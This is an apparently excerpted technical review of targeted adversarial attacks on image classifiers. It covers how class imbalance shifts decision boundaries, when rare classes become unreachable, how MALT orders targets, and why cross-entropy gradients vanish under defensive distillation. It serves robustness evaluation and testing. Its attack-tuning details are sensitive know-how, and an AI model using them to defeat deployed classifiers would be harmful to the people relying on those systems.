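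The researchers then looked for the effect in real networks. They trained two standard types, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In each dataset, three, five or seven of the ten classes were head classes. The angles between tail vectors fell to zero once the ratio was large enough, and on CIFAR-10 with VGG the simplified model predicted this threshold well.

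Another experiment separated the effect of imbalance from that of scarce tail data by keeping five or six training images in each tail class while increasing the number of head images. Accuracy on the tail classes still fell at an imbalance ratio of 1,000. Adding data for other classes can therefore make a class harder to recognise.

A complete merger is one of the few cases in which no perturbation reaches the target. The merged classes share a weight vector, so their logits differ only by their constants. If one class has a larger constant than the rest, it has a higher logit than the others on every input, and the others have no decision region. If the constants are equal, the classes always tie. Before the merger is complete, it may be easy to move an input towards the tail classes as a group but hard to reach a particular one. A tester can check for merging before running any attack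 by measuring the angles between the tail classes' weight vectors.

### Whether the shift survives long training

A theorem about linear models seems to contradict much of this account. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a straight boundary can separate two classes without error, gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, eventually approaches the maximum-margin boundary. This boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples on either side. (Margin here means a distance in the model's input space, unlike the logit margin.) The boundary depends only on the positions of those nearest examples, so copying every example of one class 100 times would not move it.

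In a simple case, the effect of class frequency gradually disappears as training continues. Suppose there are 100 copies of a common example at −1 and one rare example at +1, and the rare class's score leads the common class's by sx + b at input x. Once s is large, an example's loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the lead of its correct class. The total loss is then lowest at b = −ln(100)/2 = −2.3, so the boundary lies at x = 2.3/s. This is 0.23 from the centre, on the rare side, at s = 10, and 0.12 at s = 20. Increasing s always lowers the loss, so s keeps growing during training and the boundary moves back toward the centre.

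This drift is extremely slow. The weights grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the remaining shift requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. A lasting penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation, or weight decay) stops the growth. If the penalty holds s near 10, the boundary stays about 0.23 off centre however long training continues. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty generally does not lead to the maximum-margin solution. The experiments on minority collapse used weight decay, which Fang and colleagues say limits what the network can fit. After a merger, the network cannot label all its training examples correctly, so the theorem's assumption that the model separates the classes no longer holds.

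Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether nonlinear networks behave like the theorem's linear ones. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. The factor strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relation to the share of images labelled "dog". On average, 82% of networks with different factors agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

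L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, preserved some of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Early stopping can also preserve the effect. Users normally fine-tune a language model used in the tests for three or four passes, but its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained theoretically why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights can still matter when training is finite, partly through their effect on the margin.

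Reducing a class's weight in the loss does not have the same effect as removing its examples. When Byrd and Lipton removed training images of one class, the network assigned more test images and more random noise to the larger class. Reducing the loss on the larger class by the ratio of the class sizes did not restore the balance.

The maximum-margin rule ignores class frequencies, but it can still place the boundary closer to the rare class, because a larger sample contains more extreme values. Suppose 10,000 common examples are drawn around 0 and 100 rare ones around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the common example closest to the rare class lies at about 3.85, and the rare example closest to the common class lies at about 7.49. The boundary falls at the midpoint, 5.67, which is nearer to the rare mean. Long training can remove the effect of how often the loss counts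 each example, but it can't supply the extreme rare examples that would have moved the boundary back toward the common class.

### Tail robustness at different imbalance ratios

Adversarial training can enlarge the shift, as Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) proved in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* for two normal distributions like those above. The classifier is optimised for inputs that each move up to ε towards the other class, which in effect brings the means 2ε closer together. The shift is larger when the means are closer. With means 4 apart, a ratio of 100 and ε = 1, the boundary moves by ln(100)/2 = 2.30 instead of 1.15. It then lies 4.30 from the common mean, beyond the mean of the rare class.

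Cho and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on two-dimensional data at ratios of 1, 2 and 5, with ε = 0.5. Their formula gives these shares of tail inputs that the best classifier of each kind mislabels under attack:

| Imbalance ratio | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 32% | 41% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |

The experiment agreed with the theory. Accuracy on the tail class fell as the ratio rose, and adversarial training made the tail less robust than ordinary training did. Results were similar for networks trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and attacked with PGD at a budget of 2/255 of the brightness range. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training made these networks more robust overall but less robust on the tail classes.

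That comparison depends on the small budget. When Wu and colleagues attacked an ordinary network trained on data with an imbalance ratio of 50, using a budget of 8/255, it misclassified every test image. Ordinary training can therefore do better on tail classes only at budgets where its networks still classify some attacked images correctly.

Much of the tail's low accuracy under attack also comes from images that the network mislabels even without an attack. At a ratio of 50, an adversarially trained network in the study by Cho and colleagues correctly labelled 12.7% of tail images when clean and 1.0% under attack, compared with 52.7% and 29.3% over all classes. If every image labelled correctly under attack was also labelled correctly when clean, the attack caused errors on about 92% of the tail images that the network had labelled correctly, and on 44% of such images over all classes.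 The tail is therefore more fragile even after allowing for its poor clean accuracy, but the 1.0% figure alone exaggerates how much of the failure is due to the attack.

A higher ratio usually also means less data in total, which further complicates comparisons between ratios. Wu and colleagues found that after standard adversarial training, average accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 35.5% at a ratio of 10 to 26.0% at 100. To separate the effect of imbalance from that of having less data, they trained another network on a balanced dataset as small as the long-tailed one. Every class did worse than with the full dataset. With the long-tailed data, the head classes were more robust than in the networks trained on balanced data, and accuracy declined towards the tail. A shortage of data would not make the head classes more robust, so this result supports the explanation that imbalance shifts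 the boundaries.

These measurements mostly concern how hard it is to push an image out of its class. Head classes are more robust, so their images are harder to push into any other class, and that must include tail classes. The measurements don't show how much harder each tail class is to reach as a chosen target.

### Where adversarial examples land during training

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 network with PGD-based adversarial training and recorded its prediction for each adversarial example as training went on. On balanced CIFAR-10, the predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. On a long-tailed version, most adversarial examples received the label of a head class.

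The frequency shift predicts this contrast, but the count overstates it. Most training images in the long-tailed set come from head classes, so an image that the attack fails to move usually adds to a head class's total. An image pushed from one head class into another also adds to that total. Li and colleagues report that head labels dominate regardless of the image's original class. Counting only images that changed class, separately for each original class, would show how much of the effect remains.

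The attack was also untargeted, so the tail classes may have been only slightly farther away than other classes. When Li and colleagues reweighted the attack's loss to favour less common outcomes and also used losses designed for unequal data, about five times as many adversarial examples landed in tail classes. The reweighted examples also changed how the network trained, so the increase reflects changes in both the attack's search and the class boundaries.

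### Preferences that don't come from class frequencies

A class can also be rare in a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to its number of examples. One possible reason is a bias the network has before training, which Francazi and colleagues call initial guessing bias. With random weights, each class's output has its own average over the dataset. If these averages differ by much more than each output varies from image to image, one class has the highest output for almost every image.

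Francazi and colleagues demonstrated this bias on CIFAR-10's cat and dog images. An untrained network with tanh units and average pooling, which takes the mean of neighbouring values, usually divided the images about evenly. With ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value, the network usually gave nearly all images the same label. The random weights determined which label it gave. Input scaling can also create or strengthen the bias, and greater depth amplifies an existing bias. The bias also appears when the last layer is random and the layers below it are trained.

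Training has to remove most of this bias before the network can do well. On a balanced dataset with N classes, accuracy can be at most 1 − (G − 1/N), where G is the share of predictions that go to the most-predicted class. A two-class network that gives one label to 90% of images cannot exceed 60% accuracy, and a ten-class network with 95% accuracy can give no class more than 15% of its predictions. Francazi and colleagues found that a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear, so a network trained only briefly could keep part of it. The limit applies only to data like the balanced set, and a network could satisfy it while still favouring one class on noise or on perturbed images.

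Retraining from several random starts helps identify why a network favours one class. If the favoured class changes from run to run, the initial weights are a likely cause, but if it stays the same, the data or the design is a more likely one. Byrd and Lipton's networks nearly always labelled random noise as "cat", across different random starts and loss factors, although they had trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Something in the images, or in how the network processes them, must favour cats, because neither class frequency nor a random initial preference explains that result.

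## How far away a class is, and which target to try first

In a linear model, the weights determine how far a given input is from a class. In a neural network, the same calculation with gradients in place of weights gives an estimate, which an attacker can use to decide which target to try first. Prediction counts and class frequencies can suggest that a class is hard to reach, but they don't measure its distance from a particular input.

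### The distance to a pairwise boundary

Suppose the logit of class k at input x is zₖ = ⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ, where wₖ holds the class's weights and bₖ is its constant. The input is in source class s, and the attacker wants target class t. At the start, s leads t by zₛ − zₜ. A perturbation δ changes this lead by ⟨wₛ − wₜ, δ⟩. The shortest δ that removes the lead points directly against wₛ − wₜ, and in that direction each unit of distance reduces the lead by ‖wₛ − wₜ‖. The L2 distance to the boundary between the two classes is therefore

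(zₛ − zₜ) / ‖wₛ − wₜ‖

The numerator is the gap between the predicted class's logit and the target's, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close that gap. Doubling every logit doubles both, so the distance correctly stays the same. For an L∞ budget, the best perturbation changes every coordinate by the same magnitude, and the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights.

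The formula also gives the distance that class frequency adds. At a frequency ratio of 100, a head class gains an extra lead of 4.6, which moves the boundary farther from the head input by 4.6 / ‖wₛ − wₜ‖. If the logits change steeply, the same imbalance may add very little distance.

### When a third class is in the way

The formula compares only two classes. The point it finds may belong to neither, because a third class can have a higher logit there.

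Suppose three classes have weights A = (3, 0), B = (0, 4) and R = (1, 1), with no constants, and the input is (2, 1). The logits are 6 for A, 4 for B and 3 for R, so the model predicts A.

| Boundary | Logit gap | Norm of weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| A and R | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| B and R | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

An attacker who wants B needs a perturbation of length 0.40. The nearest point on the boundary between A and R is 1.34 away, at (0.8, 1.6), where A and R both have a logit of 2.4. B has a logit of 6.4 there, so the model predicts B, and a perturbation of length 1.34 is not enough to reach R.

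To reach R, the attacker must make it beat both A and B. R beats A only if the second feature is more than twice the first, and it beats B only if the first is more than three times the second. No two positive numbers satisfy both conditions. Features are often non-negative because many networks pass them through ReLU units. In that case, R's region shrinks to the origin, where all three classes tie. The origin is 2.24 from the input. If features can be negative, R wins just beyond the origin, so the distance is still 2.24.

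The pairwise distance is therefore only a lower bound on the distance to a chosen target. A slightly better bound is the largest of the distances needed for the target to outscore each rival class separately, but in this example that is also 1.34. In a linear model, a tester can find the exact distance by searching for the shortest perturbation that makes the target outscore every other class at once, which is a standard optimisation problem.

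An untargeted attack doesn't have this difficulty, because it only has to reach the source's nearest boundary. No third class can already outscore the source there, since that class's boundary with the source would then be nearer. The 0.40 for B is therefore exact.

The example also shows that a target can tie with the source even as the target's own logit falls. On the way to (0.8, 1.6), A's logit falls from 6 to 2.4 and R's falls from 3 to 2.4. R has a shorter weight vector than A or B, as tail classes often do, so lowering the source's logit closes most of the gap. This can also help any other class reach the source's logit.

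DeepFool, an untargeted attack, uses the pairwise formula with gradients in place of weights. It finds the nearest estimated boundary, moves to it, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Labib, Mondal and Manab (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, made it a targeted attack by always moving towards the boundary between the original class and the target. Their method continues until the model predicts the target, but it computes each step from those two classes alone. In the example above, the steps would follow the line from (2, 1) through (0.8, 1.6). B has a higher logit than R everywhere on that line, so the attack would never produce R.

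In a real network, gradients change as the attack alters the image, and the attack usually finds a path to the target. With random targets on ImageNet, Labib and colleagues reported success rates of 97% on four networks, 94% on AlexNet and 89% on a vision transformer. Some of the failures look like searches that went in the wrong direction. On one sample image, the attack failed against AlexNet after changing the image by 98% of the maximum distance, although changes of 1.5% to 13.7% were enough on the other five networks. An attacker allowed to change an image by 98% could replace it with a picture of the target, so the failure probably wasn't due to AlexNet being far more robust on that image.

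### Classes that no features can produce

R is unreachable with non-negative features because either A or B always has a logit at least as high as R's. The average of A's and B's weight vectors is (1.5, 2), which exceeds R's (1, 1) in both coordinates. So on any non-negative features, the average of A's and B's logits is at least R's logit, and the higher of the two is at least that average.

If features can have either sign, the condition is stricter. Add a fourth class with weights D = (−1, −1). Now

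R = (8/19)A + (6/19)B + (5/19)D

and the three fractions add up to 1. R's logit is a weighted average of the other three logits on every possible input. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model never predicts R, whatever the perturbation budget.

In a linear layer without constants, a class can never have the single highest score if its weight vector lies in the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors, meaning it is a weighted average of them with no negative coefficients. If its vector lies outside the hull, some features give the class the highest score.

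A class inside the hull can still win for some inputs if its constant is large enough. Suppose R has a constant of 1 and the other classes have none. R then wins inside a triangle around the origin, with corners at (0.8, 0.6), (0.17, −0.67) and (−0.63, 0.13). From the input (2, 1), the nearest corner is 1.26 away. Outside the triangle, R loses in every direction because the features are large enough to outweigh its constant. An attack that makes the features larger would therefore move away from such a class. A class inside the hull has no region if the same weighted average of the other classes' constants is at least as large as its own constant.

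Whether this can happen depends on the number of features. With C classes and at least C − 1 features, weight vectors in general position never put one class inside the hull of the others. A ten-class network with 512 features can therefore lose a class only if the vectors line up in a special way, as they do when tail classes merge. Language and translation models can have far fewer features than classes. A translation model may choose among about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) using about 1,000 features.

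Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched released models for tokens that could never have the highest logit. An earlier study had found such tokens in small language models, but its test was approximate and did not handle constants. The new search combined a fast method with an exact one:

1. Use the token's own weight vector as the features, since a vector usually has a large product with itself.
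2. If another token wins, reflect the features across the boundary between the two tokens, so that the wanted token beats that rival.
3. Repeat for up to 2,500 steps. If the wanted token wins at any point, it is reachable in feature space.
4. Otherwise, solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear conditions, that looks for features on which the token beats every rival. If none exist, the token is unreachable.

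The linear programme also finds the largest ball of features that fits inside the token's region, and the ball's radius measures how much room the token has. The search limited each feature to between −100 and 100. Running it on all the models took three days on one 12-core computer.

None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. The fast method needed fewer than 1.2 steps on average to decide whether each of their tokens was reachable. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, more than 400 in total. All 13 came from one group of 32 models with 512 features. Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters, and only two were word stems, the English "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". Both stems arose from unusual ways of splitting words, and the models could still write the words with other tokens.

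In the search, infrequent tokens were the most likely to be unreachable or to require many steps. The random starting weights also mattered a great deal. Three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in those weights needed the exact method for 8, 3 and 366 tokens. Grivas and colleagues add that a layer with random weights, 10,000 classes and more than about 30 features is likely to have no unreachable tokens, so the arrangements in the 13 models came from training.

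If a class fails this check, no input can produce it. Passing shows only that some combination of features produces the class, and the earlier layers may never generate those features from a permitted input. Grivas and colleagues raise this as an open problem, particularly for tokens whose regions their fast method had trouble finding.

### Ordering the targets

An attacker who will accept any wrong label still benefits from knowing which classes are near. Targeted attacks take a lot of compute, so AutoAttack tries only nine classes, in order of highest logit. The estimated distance to a class is its logit gap from the predicted class divided by the norm of the gradient difference, and this order ignores the norm. Suppose one class has a gap of 2 and a norm of 1, and another has a gap of 6 and a norm of 6. The first has the higher logit, but its estimated distance is 2, compared with 1 for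 the other.

The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* ranks targets by the whole fraction. MALT stands for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, where "mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. It works as follows:

1. Compute the logits of the unperturbed image and note the predicted class s.
2. Take the 100 other classes with the highest logits.
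3. For each candidate j, compute the gradients with respect to the pixels and the score (zₛ − zⱼ) / ‖∇zₛ − ∇zⱼ‖.
4. Sort the candidates from the lowest score to the highest.
5. Run a targeted attack on each of the first nine in turn, stopping at the first success. The standard choice is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

The gap in step 3 is positive. The paper's lemma subtracts in the opposite order, which makes every gap negative, so choosing the smallest value would select the farthest class. The lemma also omits the constants from the gap, although the algorithm uses complete logits.

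On the two photographs mentioned earlier, MALT succeeded with the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. On a robust ImageNet network, more of the successes came from the first target with MALT's order than with the logit order.

MALT's overall gain in success over AutoAttack was very small. The researchers tested nine networks trained for robustness, four on CIFAR-100 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and five on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under MALT was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. The largest gain on ImageNet was 0.06 points, or three of 5,000 images. On CIFAR-100 the researchers reported the best of five MALT runs, because APGD's results vary with its random choices, and took AutoAttack's figures from a public leaderboard. To reduce the effect of chance, they counted an image as an additional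 success only if MALT's target was not among AutoAttack's nine targets.

MALT's main advantage is speed. The researchers counted how many forward passes (which compute logits) and backward passes (which compute gradients) each method needs if no attack succeeds early.

| Part of the attack | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack: untargeted APGD | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted APGD on nine classes | 1,800 |
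| AutoAttack: FAB, another targeted attack, on nine classes | 2,727 |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 5,000 |
| **AutoAttack in total** | **9,727** |
| MALT: scoring 100 classes | 100 |
| MALT: targeted APGD on nine classes | 1,800 |
| **MALT in total** | **1,900** |

Almost all of the saving comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four attacks. The new order adds 100 passes to the targeted APGD attack that both methods use. With this order, MALT still broke every image that the full set of attacks broke in these experiments. On average, MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. The speed-up was smaller on CIFAR-100 because the networks were easier to attack, so AutoAttack more often succeeded before reaching its slowest part.

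As of October 2026, independent tests of MALT are hard to find, and the evidence that its ordering is better comes from its developers' experiments. Later attacks have reportedly beaten AutoAttack, but those results don't establish whether MALT's ordering is better, because an attack can beat AutoAttack without using a better order of targets.

There are also two reasons to treat the score as a rough estimate. The lemma behind it concerns the L2 norm, while the experiments limit the L∞ norm, which would require dividing by the sum of absolute gradient differences instead. More importantly, the score assumes the gradients stay nearly constant between the image and the boundary. The researchers checked this by moving images in 100 small steps to the edge of the budget. Gradients changed very little in random directions but noticeably more in the direction of an attack. On the photograph where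 the 52nd class worked, the logits changed less linearly than in other examples. The assumption may therefore be weakest on the hard images where the order of targets matters most.

A tester targeting one rare class should compute its score directly, since MALT's list covers only the 100 classes with the highest logits and may leave it out. Extending the list to all 1,000 ImageNet classes did not change MALT's overall success on one network, but those attacks counted any wrong class as a success. A low score is a reason to try a particular target early, but the attack may still fail because the perturbed input may be classified as a third class instead.

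### Whether a small region must be far away

The distance formula describes one input and one boundary. In June 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* derived a more general limit on the size of the perturbation needed to reach a chosen class, using the volume of that class's decision region.

The theorem treats an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1. For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, the cube has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions. In such a cube, most of the volume lies close to any large region. If a region fills at least half the cube, the share of the volume farther than ε from it is at most exp(−πε²).

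A target region usually fills much less than half. Suppose its volume is V. The proof first expands the region by a distance

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V) / π)

which is enough to make it fill half the cube. Otherwise the points outside the expanded region would fill more than half, and the original region, all of it farther than ε₀ from them, would have a volume below exp(−πε₀²). But that expression equals V, which is a contradiction. A further expansion by ε then brings in nearly all the remaining volume.

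An untargeted attack needs only ε, because the space outside the source's region normally fills more than half the cube already. A targeted attack needs ε + ε₀. The paper measures the perturbation by its mean squared error, γ = ε²/n, the average squared change in a pixel value. Choosing the target multiplies the permitted squared error by

(1 + ε₀/ε)² = (1 + √(ln(1/V) / (πnγ)))²

The volume enters only through the square root of a logarithm, so a region can become very much smaller without ε₀ growing much. If V stays above a fixed value and γ stays the same while the number of dimensions increases, the factor approaches 1. At the size of ordinary images it may still be large:

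| Volume V of target region | Added distance ε₀ | Factor at γ = 0.0001 | Factor at γ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.48 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 0.000001 | 2.10 | 2.4 | 41 |

An error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical change of 1% of the brightness range in each pixel value. At that error, the theorem's modest bound on the extra distance looks reasonable, even for a region with a millionth of the total volume. At an error of 0.000001, the added distance is several times the untargeted distance. The paper's final statement doubles the correction term, which loosens the limit further. For V = 0.001, the factors become 3.1 and 75.

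These factors compare two guarantees rather than two measured distances. The theorem gives an upper bound on how far an attacker might have to move the input. A small region can still be very near, and the nearest wrong class can be much closer than the untargeted bound.

The guarantee depends on the source class's images being spread widely enough through the cube. It covers at least a fraction 1 − U exp(−πnγ) of them, where U is the highest density the images reach anywhere. If they were spread evenly, U would be 1, and the guaranteed fraction would be almost 100% at an error of 0.0001 but only 38% at 0.000001.

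The paper's measurements show that real images are far from evenly spread. For each class, the researchers fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they varied most. The box's volume was e^(−λn), with λ averaging 0.80 for photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. U is then at least e^(λn), and the guarantee is uninformative unless πγ exceeds λ. For λ = 0.80, that requires a mean squared error above 0.25. An attacker allowed that much error could turn any image uniformly grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The estimates of λ relied on many altered copies of each photograph, so their exact values are uncertain, but the mean squared errors in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than the guarantee requires.

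The volume requirement may not hold for neglected classes either, because the average volume of the regions sets no minimum for the smallest one. The paper argues from that average, which is 1/m for m classes, that it is natural to assume a minimum that does not depend on the number of dimensions. V is the share of images with independent, uniformly random pixel values that the classifier assigns to the class, so a tester can estimate it by running the classifier on a sample of such images. If the classifier assigns none of them to the class, the test gives only an upper limit on V. If a class inside the convex hull has no region at all, V is zero and ε₀ is infinite.

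### What choosing the target costs in practice

Since the theorem gives no useful guarantee for real images, the paper's experiments are better evidence. They used three datasets, each scaled to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds in 15 equal classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 equal classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier has to identify which of ten generators made each one.

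ResynthDB is unequal. Two generators have more than 4,200 images each and the others have 1,100, an imbalance ratio of about 4.

The researchers trained 16 networks for each dataset and image size, combining four designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods that clean the input first. They then attacked the most robust network at each size. The attack took small gradient steps without a tight budget and stopped as soon as it succeeded. They recorded the mean squared error that targeted and untargeted attacks each needed to succeed on 90% of images. The table shows the targeted error divided by the untargeted error.

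| Dataset and target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average over targets | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Food-30, average over targets | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB, average over targets | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

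On average, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the squared error of untargeted ones, and the hardest targets needed up to 6.5 times as much. Measured as distance, the targeted perturbation was 1.5 to 2 times as large on average, and up to about 2.5 times as large for the hardest targets. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also reports that no combination of source and target was practically impossible. A tester whose targeted attack fails at several times the distance of a successful untargeted one therefore has reason to suspect a problem with the attack, at least on data like these.

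The ratios may overstate how much larger targeted perturbations need to be than untargeted ones. The researchers tuned the step size of the untargeted attack to obtain the smallest error, but used a fixed step size for the targeted attack. With better tuning, the targeted attack could have found smaller perturbations.

The comparison between image sizes is cleanest on Food-30, because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four sizes. Its average ratio fell steadily as the images grew. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell and then rose, ending higher than it began for both the average and the hardest target. The most robust network there was MobileNet at the two smaller sizes, EfficientNet at 256 pixels and a model based on CLIP at 400, so the figures reflect changes of network as well as image size. The researchers also note that the errors at the largest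 sizes were tiny, which makes their ratios sensitive to numerical noise.

Another possible reason is that the correction in the theorem's formula shrinks only if nγ, the squared L2 distance of the untargeted perturbation, grows. On Food-30, nγ rose from 3.9 at 64 pixels to 27 at 400. On ResynthDB it stayed between 0.9 and 1.8, so the formula would not predict a steady fall in the ratio there.

The same figures show that the paper's claim that larger images are easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. On Food-30, the mean squared error needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of more than five, but the L2 distance rose from 2.0 to 5.2, so the change per pixel shrank while the total change grew. To compare how close two images of different sizes are to a class, a tester therefore needs to use the same measure for both, either per pixel or in total.

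Of the three datasets, only ResynthDB provides evidence about rare classes, and that evidence is limited. Its imbalance ratio of 4 is mild compared with the ratios of 50 or 100 common in work on rare classes, and the researchers weighted the training loss to compensate. They did not break down the targeted results by class frequency, so the hardest target may have been one of the two generators with the most images.

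## Choosing a loss that does not stall

An attack reaches even a nearby class only if its steps move the input in a useful direction, and the loss determines that direction. The gradient of the most common loss, cross-entropy, can round to zero or point away from an average of all classes instead of away from the highest-scoring class. Either problem can make a nearby class look distant.

### The gradient of the cross-entropy

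Let h be the features that enter the last layer, so that zₖ = ⟨wₖ, h⟩ + bₖ. The cross-entropy for class k is −ln pₖ = −zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient with respect to h is −wₖ + Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ. Because the confidences add up to 1, this equals Σⱼ pⱼ(wⱼ − wₖ).

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the source class s, so it pushes the features along

Σⱼ pⱼ(wⱼ − wₛ)

A targeted attack lowers the loss of the target class t, so it pushes them along

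Σⱼ pⱼ(wₜ − wⱼ)

The network's earlier layers translate this push into changes to pixels. The source contributes nothing to the untargeted sum, so the remaining weights add up to 1 − pₛ. In the targeted sum, they add up to 1 − pₜ. With only two classes, both attacks push in the same direction, wₜ − wₛ, but with different strengths:

| Target's logit minus source's logit | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
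| Untargeted factor, 1 − pₛ | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Targeted factor, 1 − pₜ | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

An untargeted attack on an input the classifier is confident about starts with almost no gradient. A targeted attack starts with a full gradient, still has half of it when the target class is as probable as the original class, and loses the rest only after the target becomes the predicted class.

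Papers on targeted attacks often attribute failures to the cross-entropy's gradient vanishing after the model already predicts the target. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that the target's lead over other classes grew quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same saturation. This saturation matters to an attacker who wants a large lead on a surrogate so that an unseen model will also predict the target, and such attacks often use a different loss. It does not prevent an attack from reaching the target on the model it is attacking.

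### When a small gradient becomes zero

PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient 0.00005 times its normal size produces exactly the same step. But the attack stalls if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

With two classes, the source's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is its lead. At a lead of about 17, adding e^(−g) to 1 in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, gives exactly 1. The computed value of 1 − pₛ is then zero, so an untargeted attack no longer lowers the source's logit. It can still raise the other logits, because single precision can store much smaller numbers when they are not added to 1, but at a lead of roughly 100 the other classes' confidences also become zero. In the common 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, the source's confidence rounds to 1 at a lead of about 8.

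Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had proposed as robust. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on 1,000 images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits made the attack much stronger, although it does not change the predicted classes. In the main tests, the network's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under an attack using cross-entropy, but 41.2% under one using differences between logits.

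Defensive distillation causes the same problem through training. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's softmax confidences, again dividing by T. The second network is used without the division, so its logits are about T times as large as usual. The defence's developers reported that attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100.

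Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reimplemented defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With a loss computed from logits, their attack succeeded on every image, even with the hardest target. With distillation, the average L2 perturbation for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved the classes somewhat farther away, but most of its apparent protection came from the failure of earlier attacks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired one of these attacks by shrinking the inputs to softmax and making two other minor changes. The repaired attack reached the chosen digit on 96.4% of images.

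Distillation stopped some targeted attacks, even though the formula gives a targeted attack a full gradient at the start. The order of the arithmetic can explain this. If a program computes pₜ before taking its logarithm, the confidence of a target whose logit trails the largest by more than about 100 rounds to zero, and the program can no longer compute the gradient. Computing the cross-entropy directly from the logits avoids this problem.

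### What softmax explains about rare targets

In an untargeted attack, the gradient moves the features towards each wrong class in proportion to the classifier's confidence in that class. An imbalance ratio of 100 can leave a tail class's logit ln 100 below that of a head class that fits the input equally well, which gives the tail class a hundredth of the head class's weight in the gradient. The attack therefore moves mainly towards classes that already have high scores, and it will seldom end in a rare class, even when rare classes are only slightly farther away than common ones.

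In a targeted attack, low starting confidence in the target class does not weaken the gradient, provided the program computes the cross-entropy from the logits. If such an attack never reaches a rare target, there must be another cause. The target's logit may start far below the top class's, or it may rise slowly as the pixels change. A third class's region may also lie between the input and the target's region, or the search may have stopped at a local optimum.

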